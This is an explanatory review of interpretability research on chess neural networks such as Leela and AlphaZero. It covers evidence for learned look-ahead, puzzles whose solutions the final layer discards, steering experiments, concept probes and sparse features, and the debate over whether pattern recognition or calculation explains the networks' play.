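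The rook's move to h6 is also the 3rd move of the solution. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that it might be attractive as an immediate move because it pins a pawn. Alternatively, the network may have marked h6 as the rook's future square. The output stage can only score moves for the current turn, so it would turn this into a preference for playing the rook there at once. A single example can't show which explanation is right. Researchers could check how often the 3rd move briefly becomes the top choice in puzzles where it is already legal.

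### Forgotten puzzles

In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force mate by taking on f1 with the queen. This move is the top choice at every layer from 0 to 13, and its probability reaches 88% at layer 12. It then falls to 31% at layer 13 and 6% in the final output, where the top choice is a losing queen retreat to c8, with 37%.

The correct move can lead at an early layer even if the network has not worked out the mate. At layer 0, four different queen captures share 98% of the probability in this position, so the winning capture may lead there only because early layers favour captures. The definition of a forgotten puzzle also includes cases where the correct move finishes narrowly behind another move. In one such puzzle, the correct queen sacrifice ends with 35.99% and the move ranked above it with 36.12%.

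Sandmann and colleagues therefore tested whether look-ahead was present in these puzzles. They selected difficult puzzles with a predictable reply, much as Jenner and colleagues had, but kept those in which the correct move led at an earlier layer and not in T82's final output. They also required T82 to assign more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves in the principal variation once the earlier moves had been played. This left 8,648 puzzles. In 3,781 of them (44%), the correct move still led at layer 13, so only the final layer displaced it.

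Forgetting is not limited to T82. Sandmann and colleagues also found it in four other Leela networks, which differ in size and training.

### Look-ahead in forgotten puzzles

For forgotten puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues chose altered positions that lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1. They could not use the requirement that its probability fall below 10%, because it starts low in these puzzles. They found suitable alterations for 7,460 puzzles. For patching, they used the 5,597 in which the squares of interest did not overlap.

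In forgotten puzzles, the network's output still depends on the 3rd move's target square. In 85.9% of these puzzles, patching that square lowers the log odds of the correct move more than 95% of patches on random squares do. The single attention weight in head L12H12 from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's target square also still carries information. In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, removing it has a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. In the example with the capture on f1, removing it lowers the probability of the winning move from 5.8% to 1.0%.

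In forgotten puzzles, probes identify the 3rd move with up to 79% accuracy, compared to 90% in solved puzzles. Probes on a network with random parameters also do worse on forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap may be because their follow-ups are harder to guess. The 79% is still notable because the network does not play the 1st move of that line.

Sandmann and colleagues conclude that look-ahead works normally in these puzzles. The patching and probe results support this, but it is less clear how often look-ahead put the correct move first. The 44.4% given earlier for removing the weights in both L12H12 and L13H3 comes from puzzles where patching had a clear effect. Across all 3,781 puzzles where the correct move leads at layer 13, removing these weights made it lose the lead in only 32.2%, compared to 8.4% in a control. The information may also take other routes, so look-ahead could be responsible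 in more puzzles than this. But in the remaining puzzles, a simpler preference for captures or checks could also explain the lead.

### What the value network adds

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value network gives a higher evaluation to the position after the correct move. In the f1 example, it gives Black a 99.8% chance of winning after the capture and a 98.9% chance of losing after the retreat to c8.

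These evaluations come from separate forward passes on the later positions, so they do not show that T82 had computed the solution when it chose its move. In the puzzle position itself, the value network gives average chances of 21.6% for a win, 42.1% for a draw and 36.3% for a loss. After the correct move, the winning chance is 75.6%.

The low figure before the move makes sense if the value network takes into account what the policy is likely to play. If π(m) is the policy's probability for move m and W(s + m) is the player's winning chance after it, the winning chance in position s should be about

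W(s) = Σ_m π(m) · W(s + m)

In forgotten puzzles, this sum averages 23.0%, close to the value network's direct output of 21.6%. The correct move has an average probability of 16.9% and leads to a winning chance of about 76%, so it contributes 12.8 of the 23 percentage points. The value output therefore behaves like a forecast of how games will go if the network tends to play its usual moves, including mistakes, and not simply like an estimate of the position under best play.

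### A late preference for safe moves

In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. In 68.3% of them, T82 replaces it with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues propose that the last layers favour safe play, which is usually sensible but sometimes leads T82 to discard a winning combination.

To measure such preferences, they used the hand-written evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, a version from 2016. These terms give scores for features such as king safety and threats against pieces. For each term c, they calculated the average change that a layer's policy would bring about:

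Δc = Σ_m π(m) · [c(s + m) − c(s)]

Suppose a layer gives 70% to a move that improves the king's safety by 0.2 pawns, and 30% to one that worsens it by 0.3. Its Δc for king safety is 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.05. A later layer that gives 90% to the safer move and 10% to the other would have a Δc of 0.15.

In 10,000 positions from engine games, the early and middle layers put more weight on threats against the opponent and on exposing the opponent's king. From about layer 11, the policy shifts towards protecting its own king and reducing the opponent's threats. Playing strength also rises most in these layers, so the preference for safety is probably useful in ordinary games.

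The g6 puzzle shows how this preference could go wrong. After the knight lands on g6, a black pawn attacks it. A measure based only on the resulting position can count this as a danger to White, even though capturing the knight allows mate. In Stockfish, a "threat" is a feature of the position, such as an undefended piece, so a preference for reducing threats need not involve predicting a particular reply.

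### Reducing the weight on safety

A correlation between late layers and safe moves does not show that one causes the other, so Sandmann and colleagues tried to weaken the preference directly. For each Stockfish term and layer, they calculated which small change in the activations would most increase the complete network's Δc. Averaging over ordinary positions and all 64 squares gave one direction v of 768 numbers. They then added a multiple of this direction to the activations on every square:

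h_new = h + k · A · v

where A is the average size of the activations at that layer and k is the strength. A negative k makes the network care less about the feature.

The best setting reduced the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13, with k = −0.5. It raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4% on the 10,000 general puzzles from Ruoss and colleagues. To avoid fitting the setting to the test puzzles, the team chose the strength on one random half and measured the result on the other, over 200 random splits. On the whole set, T82 with this change solved 519 puzzles it had missed before but failed 129 it had solved.

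The same setting recovered 71.7% of 8,595 forgotten puzzles that were not used to choose it. Changes in random directions helped far less. An experiment at layer 2 also gives the safety explanation some support. Increasing the weight on the opponent's exposed king there raised the overall share of puzzles solved to 92.1%. In the forgotten puzzles that this recovered, about three quarters of the gain in the correct move's log odds appeared only in the final layer. The early change therefore seems to work mainly by weakening the final layer's effect on the correct move.

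Puzzle solutions are often sacrifices, so almost anything that makes T82 more willing to give up pieces could raise its score. The gains on puzzles therefore do not show that T82 would play better games with less concern for safety. The best setting also solved 34.4% of the puzzles whose solution T82 had not found at any layer, which suggests that it does more than restore discarded solutions. Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the Stockfish terms simply mark captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Terms that separate these types of move better tend to work better, but three of the four safety terms work better than this relationship predicts. The exception is the player's own king safety, which helps only in the last layers.

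Sandmann and colleagues ran these interventions only on T82, so the explanation may not hold for the other networks that forget puzzles. The Stockfish terms are only stand-ins for whatever the network represents, and they measure positions just one move ahead. The study does not identify the parts of the last layers that favour safe moves or explain how they do it.

Lin and colleagues found a similar problem in the newer BT4 network with a different method. In one position, White can mate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7. They traced this to features that give too much weight to defense, particularly those connected with the pawn on g2. This supports the safe-play explanation in a second network, but the evidence is a single position where finding the win requires no look-ahead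 beyond the current move.

### Would training have asked for the correct move?

T82's policy learned to match the results of search, not to solve puzzles. If the search chose the safe move in these positions, discarding the solution would be what the policy was trained to do. To check this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search with the settings used to generate T82's training data.

The resulting target puts an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move, which is its top move in 99.4% of forgotten puzzles. In 77.5% of these puzzles, the policy read from layer 13 is closer to the target than the final policy is. These positions probably never occurred in training, but if they had, training would have pushed the network towards the solution.

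The last layer still lowers the policy loss by an average of about 0.23 per puzzle across the forgotten and solved puzzles combined. It raises the loss from 1.72 to 2.22 on forgotten puzzles but lowers it from 1.03 to 0.52 on the 23,601 solved ones. Training optimizes a layer for its average effect, so a preference that is harmful in a minority of positions can remain.

Search can also correct the mistake during play, but a network that plays from a single forward pass has no such correction. With a budget of 8 positions, the full engine finds the correct move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles, and with 800 it does so in 97.8%. If the search takes its policy from layer 13 instead, these figures rise to 75.3% and 98.6%. The final layer thus increases the amount of search needed to find the solution, but a longer search rarely misses it.

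### What a wrong move and a readable line can show

In a forgotten puzzle, T82 can represent the follow-up and use it to support the correct move, yet still play a different one. Tests that count only solved puzzles may therefore underestimate how often the network looks ahead. But the forgotten puzzles were selected because the correct move ranked first at some layer, so they don't show that a correct calculation precedes every wrong move.

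*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reports a similar case in language models that give the wrong answer when they count repeated pieces of text. Probes could still read the correct count from the activations, but the wrong answer became dominant about 85 to 93% of the way through the network.

Being able to read a line from the network also doesn't show that the line decided the move. An intervention that lowers the correct move's log odds shows only that the line had some influence. Suppose look-ahead adds 2 to the log odds of a sacrifice and a preference for safety subtracts 5. Removing the look-ahead would lower the log odds by 2, but the network would reject the sacrifice either way. Jenner and colleagues avoided this problem by using puzzles that T82 solves, so the move supported by the line is also the move T82 plays.

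The same caution applies to the opponent's replies. The probes in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* generally read these best at layer 13, after which only one layer remains to use the information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows why this matters, using networks that count objects in images. In the last layers, probes could read the count with over 90% accuracy from the parts of the image containing the objects, but replacing the activations for those parts no longer changed the answer. Replacing them did change the answer in the middle layers, where the probes were less accurate.

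Forgotten puzzles also complicate the search for a player model. One possible sign of such a model is that the network predicts one reply but rates another as stronger. The same disagreement could arise when the player's move allows a winning sacrifice of the kind that T82 finds in earlier layers and then discards. In that position, T82's policy would favour a safe reply, while its value network would usually rate the position after the sacrifice as better for the opponent. This would look like a prediction that the opponent will err, even though T82 makes the same mistake when choosing its own moves.

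## Threats, defences and plans as concepts inside AlphaZero and Leela

The experiments on Leela's look-ahead examine the network for particular moves, such as the rook's move to h4. Older research looks for the concepts that players use to describe a position, including threats, king safety and long-term plans. Some of these concepts concern the opponent and are easily mistaken for predictions of the opponent's replies.

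### How a threat differs from a reply

In the g6 puzzle, Black's pawn on h7 guards g6 in the current position, whatever White is about to play. Its capture on g6 is a reply that can happen only if White puts a piece there. A network could therefore represent that the pawn guards g6 without having considered the knight move.

Whether a square is guarded depends only on the current position, s. The opponent's reply is a move in s + m, the position after the player's move m. To work out the reply, a network has to account for how a particular move m changes the position.

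A threat is something the opponent could do if it were their turn now, and the player often responds by preventing it. Suppose Black threatens mate on h2 and White brings a knight back to defend. A network that picks the knight move probably represents the mate on h2, but it should expect Black to play something else. A probe that detects threats perfectly would therefore mispredict Black's reply. Some replies also become possible only after the player moves, for instance when the player's own piece was blocking the opponent's bishop.

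### Probing AlphaZero for human concepts

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov, former world champion Vladimir Kramnik and others searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that human players use. A longer 2021 preprint with the same title describes the experiments in more detail. Unlike Leela's transformers, AlphaZero's network is convolutional, so each step passes information only between neighbouring squares. It has 20 layers with 16,384 activations each.

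The researchers took positions from 100,000 human games and had software calculate the value of each concept in each position. They used 93 scores from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation and wrote 116 further concepts themselves. For each concept, they trained a probe that adds up the activations z of one layer with learned weights:

g(z) = w · z + b

For yes-or-no concepts, the probe converts this sum into a probability. A penalty pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe uses only a small share of the activations. The team repeated this for every layer and for many snapshots of the network over a million training steps. The controls included the raw input and the untrained network.

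A yes-or-no probe scores 0 if it does no better than guessing and 1 if it is always right, so 90% accuracy gives a score of 0.8. For numerical concepts, the score is the share of the variation that the probe explains. McGrath and colleagues present most scores as plots and describe them in words. These are the concepts most relevant to the opponent's options, with queen captures by the player for comparison:

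| Concept | Definition | How well the probes read it |
|---|---|---|
| Mate threat | The opponent could mate in one move if the player passed | Accurately, and better with each stage of the network |
| Threats | Stockfish's score for attacks on pieces, as a difference between the two sides | Relatively poorly, and best in the early layers |
| King safety | Stockfish's score for attackers and shelter around the king, as a difference between the two sides | Much better from about 32,000 training steps |
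| Queen capture | The player can take the opponent's queen | Accurately |

The probe results for threats and king safety are weak evidence of how a network represents the opponent's side in particular, because each concept is measured as one side's score minus the other's. A network could represent the opponent's threats well and the player's own threats badly, and the probe would still predict the difference poorly. McGrath and colleagues also suggest that AlphaZero may weigh threats differently from Stockfish, or may spread the information over more activations than the probe can use.

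In well-trained networks, the probes detect threats most accurately at an early layer and much less accurately in later layers. The network may use this information for further calculations and then discard it, or convert it into a form that a linear probe can't detect. For most other concepts, probe accuracy stops improving after about layer 10, which suggests that the later layers select moves or compute things the team didn't probe for.

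To find out which concepts matter for AlphaZero's evaluation, the team used six of Stockfish's scores to predict the value output. Material, meaning the pieces each side has, became important early in training, while king safety, threats and mobility gained substantial weight only from about 32,000 steps. Kramnik had a similar impression from games between snapshots, before seeing the other results. He found that the 64,000-step version understood king safety better than the 32,000-step one, and that the 128,000-step version was better at judging which attacks would succeed. However, a concept can help predict the value output even if the network doesn't use it to calculate the value.

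### The evidence for one-move look-ahead

Mate threats are the concept closest to a prediction about the opponent. Recognising one depends on whether the king could escape after the opponent's move, not only on which squares the opponent attacks. The preprint concludes from the probe's accuracy that AlphaZero has learned "at least a single-move lookahead" and models the consequences of its opponent's potential moves. The published version more cautiously calls one-step planning "arguably" encoded.

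But in this definition the player passes, which the rules of chess do not allow, and the opponent's mating move is played from the present position. A network could therefore recognise the threat without predicting how the opponent will reply to the network's own move. If the network then chooses a move that stops the mate, the reply will not be the threatened mate.

The probe might also rely on something simpler, such as an exposed king near an enemy queen. Half of its positions contain a mate threat, and the king may often be safer in the other half. The probe could then score well even if the network had not calculated any mate. A stricter test would use pairs of positions in which moving one pawn gives the king an escape square and changes little else.

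McGrath and colleagues based a second argument on the mistakes of a probe trained to predict Stockfish's total evaluation from layer 10. They looked at the largest 0.05% of its errors, about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. In 12 of these, the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 Black's queen could be taken.

They attribute this to how the two programs search. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through a queen exchange, so its network has to recognise that White is about to win the queen back. Stockfish searches further whenever an exchange is under way, so its evaluation does not need to account for the recapture. The explanation is plausible, but the network would need to detect only that a white piece attacks the black queen. That is again a fact about the present position, and the capture here is White's own move.

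The preprint also reports patterns that the team found without choosing concepts in advance. The team used non-negative matrix factorisation to break each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns. One pattern in layer 3 appears to count how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square. Others show the diagonal moves available to each side. Longer diagonal moves appear only after several layers because information spreads gradually across the board. The team interpreted these patterns by looking at example positions, and most patterns in the later layers remain unexplained.

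McGrath and colleagues did not test whether changing AlphaZero's activations would change its chosen move. They say their probes measure correlation, not causation, and warn that interventions might push the network into states it never reaches in normal use. Outside researchers can't easily run this experiment because DeepMind has not released the network.

### Plans taken from AlphaZero's search

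A plan extends over several moves, so it might seem closer to look-ahead than a threat is. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that explain why AlphaZero prefers one line of play to another. They wanted to find ideas new to human players and teach them to grandmasters.

For each position, AlphaZero's search supplied a line it preferred and a line it rejected. The team ran the network on every position in both lines and recorded the activations of one layer. They then looked for a direction v with as few non-zero entries as possible that satisfied

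v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t for every step t

where z⁺_t and z⁻_t are the activations after t moves of the preferred and rejected lines. If the direction stands for active pieces, for example, the pieces should be at least as active at every step of the preferred line. The inequality can also point the other way, for plans that avoid something, such as the loss of a piece.

These lines alternate between the player's moves and the opponent's. A rejected line can branch off after the first move, so some comparisons may depend on which reply the opponent chooses. If a concept concerns only the player, the team uses only every second position.

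One of the plans depends on a particular reply. White moves a bishop to g5, Black pushes a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the black king, and White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn on h6. The grandmaster who saw this position wanted to play the bishop to e3 at once.

The same AlphaZero search chose the moves for both sides, so the pawn move is the search's own suggestion for Black. A human player might say that White provoked a weakness, which sounds like a prediction about the opponent's psychology. Schut and colleagues similarly say that AlphaZero is trained to play optimally, while people may exploit an opponent's limited strength, time or energy. An earlier version of their paper, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes AlphaZero as trained to evaluate positions "assuming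 optimal play". However, the self-play games it learns from include its own mistakes.

The team counted a concept as useful only if it could be taught to an earlier snapshot of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in the relevant positions. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts. A further filter removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games described them too well.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in a three-phase test. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

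| Grandmaster | Before studying the lines | After studying the lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and did worse on 2. No comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero games, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for the kind of surprising move that AlphaZero tends to play. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility and call the result a proof of concept.

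The test concerns what people can learn from AlphaZero's search and does not establish what the network computes in a single forward pass. When the method reads the activations for Black's reply, pawn to h6, the search has already made that move in the input, so the network does not have to predict it. To test for look-ahead, researchers would have to find the pawn move in the activations from the original position, before White plays the bishop to g5. McGrath and colleagues inferred one-move look-ahead from what their probes could read, but neither AlphaZero study tested whether the network uses expected future moves to choose its current move.

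### Splitting Leela's network into sparse features

Probes can find only the concepts that researchers think to look for. Lin and colleagues avoided this limitation in Leela's BT4 network by training extra components to imitate each layer using a large set of simple *features*. Only a few features are active at once, so it is easier to work out what each one responds to.

BT4 has 15 layers and 1,024 activations per square. In each layer, a feed-forward step processes every square separately. If x is the input to this step on one square, the replacement component computes

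z = Top-K(W_E x + b_E)

ŷ = W_D z + b_D

The first line computes 16,384 numbers, one per feature, and sets all but the 30 largest to zero. The second line approximates the original output by adding up a fixed pattern for each active feature, scaled by that feature's number. Training adjusts the matrices W_E and W_D and the constants b_E and b_D to make the approximation as close as possible.

The attention step gets a similar replacement with another 16,384 features. Each of these features can also be traced to the squares its information came from. For example, a feature active on h7 might get most of its strength from a bishop on d3, which suggests it represents the bishop's control of h7.

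Three chess players rated from 1 to 5 how consistently each component responded to the same thing. The feed-forward features averaged 4.15 and the attention features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's original neurons. The replacements explain more than 60% of the variation in each step's output, but the part they miss could also contain information about future moves.

Monroe and colleagues used a related method on two layers of Maia-3, the network that imitates human players, and found features for forks and pins that are most active on the squares involved in the tactic. They describe these results as preliminary. Forks and pins are again facts about the current position.

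### Features for the opponent's threats

Lin and colleagues proposed a rule for what each of 21 features represents and checked each rule automatically on many positions. *Precision* is the share of a feature's active squares that match the rule. *Recall* is the share of all matching squares where the feature is active. The table lists the features that concern the opponent's options, plus one for BT4's own move for comparison.

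| What the feature marks | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| A square where the opponent's queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| A square where an opposing rook or queen could give check within two moves, with at most two pieces in the way | 98.3% | 39.5% |
| The player's own rook or queen, if a check would lead to its loss | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| A square that an opposing rook guards along its rank | 99.3% | 23.8% |
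| The target square of BT4's own top move | 99.2% | 78.7% |

When the mate-threat feature is active, a mate threat is present about two-thirds of the time, but the feature misses nine out of ten such threats. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network divides broad concepts among several narrower features, which would explain the low recall. A probe like the one used on AlphaZero can combine many activations, so it could detect mate threats well even if no single feature did.

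The feature for a rook or queen lost to a check is the closest to a line of play. The opponent gives check, the player's king has to move, and the opponent captures the piece behind it. But this sequence starts with the opponent's move from the present position, and it can be recognised from the arrangement of the pieces alone. The feature for checks within two moves allows the opponent two moves in a row. None of the 21 rules describes a reply to the move that BT4 is about to play.

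### A mate in one that BT4 rates too low

BT4's policy network found the solution 99.6% of the time on 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles. Lin and colleagues used the rare exception mentioned earlier, in which the queen's mating capture on h7 gets only 28.8%, to test whether features for attacks and defences affect the network's choice.

A white bishop on d3 supports the capture, so the black king can't take the queen. Black's rook on f7 can't take it either, because a black knight on g7 is in the way. The feature for squares guarded by an opposing rook is correctly active on g7 but not on h7.

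The researchers copied this feature's activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook guarded h7 too. The probability of the mating move fell from 28.8% to 9.3%, and later features for a queen attack on h7 weakened or disappeared. BT4 therefore uses information about the opponent's defenders when it chooses this move. A guard on h7 would also let the opponent recapture after a capture there, so the experiment comes close to inserting a predicted reply. But the feature marks guarded squares whether or not the player is about to move to them.

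The low probability depends mostly on White's pawn on g2. Lin and colleagues removed the pawn from the board and, separately, removed only the feature that detects it.

| White's move | Original position | Pawn removed | Pawn feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, mate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7 | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

They suggest that BT4 overestimates White's defences. The g2 pawn protects White's queen on h3 and stands in front of the king, so BT4 does not treat an attack as urgent. Removing the pawn feature causes a 37% drop in a later feature for queen exchanges, which tends to be stronger when the player's queen is protected.

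The pawn feature clearly has a large effect, but the reason is less clear. Removing it raised the probability of mate by 62 percentage points and almost eliminated the queen's capture on d7. When the researchers weakened the queen-exchange feature directly, the probability of mate rose by only 3.6 points, and the capture became 2 points more likely. The queen's protection can therefore account for only a small part of the pawn feature's effect.

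The researchers also copied a feature for rook checks onto g7 to make that square seem dangerous. This too had a small effect, lowering the probability of the pawn capture there from 35.8% to 32.6%. How the g2 pawn leads to BT4's choice remains mostly unexplained. The mistake can't come from predicting the wrong reply to the queen's capture, because that capture is mate and allows no reply.

### Looking for a feature that represents a reply

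Lin and colleagues give several more examples in which BT4 takes account of the opponent. In one, Black's queen and rook threaten mate on h7, and White brings a knight to defend that square. A feature on h7 in the second-to-last layer indicates that the knight can defend the square, and a feature in the last layer carries this information to the square where the knight lands. The information goes beyond the current position, since the knight defends h7 only after it has moved. But it concerns the effect of White's own move, after which Black can no longer play the mate on h7.

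Another example has the same combination as the g6 puzzle. BT4 has features for the rook's attack on h4, and an attention feature in the last layer carries information from h4 to g6. The researchers also identify a feature for Black's h7 pawn guarding g6. The player's follow-up is therefore represented as a future move, but Black's reply appears only as a guarded square. The features on h4 may also encode the capture, but this example doesn't show whether they do.

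Only one example includes a specific reply that is not an obvious recapture. In a complicated middlegame, BT4 gives a probability of 42.7% to a knight sacrifice on e5, the only move that keeps White's advantage. Lin and colleagues write that the network also considers plausible answers, such as Black moving the queen to e7. They do not test a feature for this queen move against a rule, or remove such a feature to see whether BT4 still chooses the sacrifice. The example is therefore weak evidence that BT4 encodes a reply, though it suggests where to look for one.

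No reply feature has been confirmed, but this is also weak evidence that none exists, because the replacements for all 15 layers contain 491,520 features and Lin and colleagues published rules for 21 of them. Researchers could use the same checking method to search for reply features automatically. They would run BT4 on a position, play its top move, and run it again to find its top reply for the opponent. Then they would look for features in the *first* run that are active on the target square of that reply.

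Many of the matches would be features that mark guarded squares, because opponents often recapture. To exclude these, the search should use positions where the reply becomes possible only after the player's move, or where the player has just prevented the opponent's main threat. A feature that still marked the right square could not simply be detecting an existing threat or guard. Removing that feature should then change BT4's choice when the move depends on the reply, and have little effect otherwise.

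## Tests on composed chess problems and the pattern-recognition explanation

In 2024, the LessWrong author p.b. objected to the work of Jenner and colleagues, arguing that a network that never worked out a line of play would still need to represent guarded squares, open files and mating squares such as h4, because the combinations it recognises depend on them. The author then tested Leela on problems that human composers had designed to be hard to guess.

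### Patterns that span several moves

In comments on a post about the study by Jenner and colleagues, p.b. described how a network could learn the knight move in the g6 puzzle without looking ahead. The network would first learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the black king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. At this stage it would also play the move in some positions where the move fails. Further training would add exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6, or a black knight on g2 that guards h4. Eventually the pattern would include nearly everything that decides whether the combination works.

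Such a network would produce many of the findings attributed to look-ahead. Its preference for the knight move would depend on h4, because the pattern requires that square to be safe for the rook. Patching h4 would therefore make the knight move less likely, and a probe could learn to identify h4 as the target of the 3rd move. The pattern would also include the black pawn that has to leave h7, so a probe could identify the opponent's reply. In p.b.'s view, the network's accuracy already implies most of this, because if it usually judges such positions correctly, the relevant facts must somehow affect its output.

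The pattern-recognition and look-ahead explanations predict different moves in new combinations. Suppose no training game had contained a piece blocking this kind of rook mate. A network that relied on patterns might still have a general mechanism for working out where a bishop can go, as p.b. accepts, but it would play the losing sacrifice because nothing in its training connected the bishop to this combination. A network that looked ahead would follow the capture and the check, find the block on h6 and reject the sacrifice the first time it was given the position.

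Jenner doubted that there is a clear boundary between pattern recognition and look-ahead, because a learned pattern can become more general by degrees. A network that has learned about a bishop blocking a rook mate on h4 might apply this only to h4, to any rook mate on the h-file, or to rook mates anywhere, and perhaps even to mates by bishops or to a rook trapping a queen. p.b. answered that the two are clearly different in people. A strong player would play the g6 sacrifice instantly in a fast game, whereas calculation takes effort and can give near-certainty about a combination the player has never seen.

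p.b. also proposed a thought experiment. Train a network to predict both the best move and whether the position contains a forced mate, but remove one tactical pattern from the mate examples only. The network would still know each move of the combination. If it could look ahead, it could follow those moves and recognise the mate at the end. Jenner expected a network to pass this test for a narrow pattern in any case, if both predictions came from simple outputs on top of shared layers. A pass would then say little about look-ahead, although a failure would count against it.

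### The test on 1,895 problems

In September 2024, p.b. published a test that needed no retraining. It used composed problems, which differ from the positions in Leela's training games and which people usually can't solve without calculating. p.b. collected 193,704 of them from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. After removing problems with invented rules and checking the solutions with Stockfish, p.b. had 54,424 left, all with White to move and win.

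In many of these, White has an overwhelming advantage and the difficulty lies in finding the *fastest* win, which Leela was never trained to do. p.b. therefore kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move, of which 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten. (Chess problems count only White's moves, so a mate in three has five moves in the sense used here.)

The test compared Leela's policy and value outputs. p.b. reasoned that if Leela finds the first move because it has worked out the mate, its value output should also show a high chance of winning. If it has only recognised a promising kind of position, the predicted chance may be moderate or low.

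Leela's top choice was correct in a little over half of the problems. It solved deeper mates more often than shallow ones, whereas people and search-based chess engines find deeper mates harder. Its predicted winning chance averaged around 40% for the mates it solved, whatever their depth, and around 30% for those it missed. Among solved problems, the average predicted chance fell to zero when White was far enough behind in material, even though White was winning in all of them.

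p.b. concluded that deliberate calculation cannot account for a substantial part of Leela's skill at puzzles or at predicting results. The post also conceded that the results would fit a mixture, in which patterns do most of the work and look-ahead occasionally helps.

### What the depths and winning chances show

The result for depth is weaker evidence than it seems. A problem counted as solved if Leela's first move was right, so longer mates did not require it to find more moves. p.b. also suggested that short mates have more surprising first moves, because the composer has fewer later moves to make clever. The comparison therefore mixes the length of a mate with how easy its first move is to guess.

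Results differ on other puzzles. Lin and colleagues found that Leela's newer BT4 network solves 99.6% of mates in one, but *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) reports that it solves only 77% of mates in four. This drop does not prove look-ahead either. If a solution has to include all four of White's moves, a network that finds each with a probability of 94% would solve about 78% of the puzzles (0.94⁴).

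The winning chances are more informative, but they may partly repeat what the policy already shows. Suppose Leela's value output averages the winning chances after each move, weighted by the policy's probabilities, and that White's chance is 75% after the solution and 20% after any other move. If the policy gives the solution 36%, the value output should be

0.36 × 75% + 0.64 × 20% ≈ 40%

If the policy gives the solution 18%, the predicted winning chance should be about 30%. These invented figures reproduce both of p.b.'s averages, and in both cases the policy is unsure of the solution. If the value output works this way, a predicted winning chance of 40% means that Leela was often choosing among several plausible moves without having worked out that one of them wins. It would not show what Leela does in puzzles where its policy is confident.

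### Jenner's reply and the dispute over filtering

Jenner's explanation was similar. Many of the composed problems may be too hard for Leela, which then gets the first move right partly by luck, because the move looks natural for other reasons. Jenner and colleagues had tried to exclude such cases by discarding puzzles that a much weaker network could solve. Jenner made four predictions about p.b.'s problems:

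- The interventions would have smaller effects than in the original study.
- The weak network would give the correct first move a substantial probability.
- Leela would be much less confident than on the original puzzles.
- Leela would often get later moves wrong after finding the first.

p.b. had considered filtering with a weaker network but expected an objection: the test would select puzzles that such networks are bad at, then report that a bigger one is bad at them too. Both concerns are reasonable, because the two studies ask different things. To show that look-ahead exists, it makes sense to choose puzzles where guessing fails and Leela succeeds. To estimate how much of Leela's success depends on look-ahead, researchers need puzzles that they have not selected in this way.

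One solution would be to keep all 1,895 problems and sort them by the probability the weak network assigns to the correct move. If Jenner is right, the gap in Leela's winning chances between solved and unsolved problems should be larger where that probability is low. Jenner offered to test the predictions if p.b. disagreed with them, but the discussion turned to definitions instead.

The two agreed on more than their titles suggest. Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected most of the network's parameters to store knowledge and patterns. In the earlier discussion, Jenner had said that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from very good decisions in normal positions. Miłosz and colleagues' results fit this. When they trained BT4 further on puzzles alone,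 it made the largest tactical gains in their study but lost roughly 260 Elo in full games.

p.b. and Jenner still disagreed about what learning to calculate would look like. p.b. expected a turning point in training, after which a general algorithm replaces much of the stored knowledge, and doubted that Leela had reached it. Jenner imagined a range from a look-up table to exhaustive search, with Leela far from both ends and no particular turning point between them.

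### Fitting patterns to the interventions

The experiments on attention heads limit what the stored patterns could be like. In some puzzles, removing the single attention weight from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's in head L12H12 greatly weakens the network's preference for the correct move. A stored pattern could explain this, since the weight could carry the fact that the 3rd move's target square is available. But the head does this for sacrifices on many different squares, using the same learned matrices, so the network can't simply have a separate pattern for every arrangement of pieces. Its patterns would have to share components and describe relations, such as a capture on one square allowing mate on another.

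Blocking the piece-movement heads' rook-like connections from a square that the rook hasn't reached yet often weakens the network's preference for the 1st move. This could be because a general mechanism checks what a rook would attack from that square. Defenders of the pattern-recognition explanation would then also have to concede that the network works out a consequence of a future move, even if a small one. Their explanation would depend on the claim that the network can't combine such checks into lines unlike those in its training.

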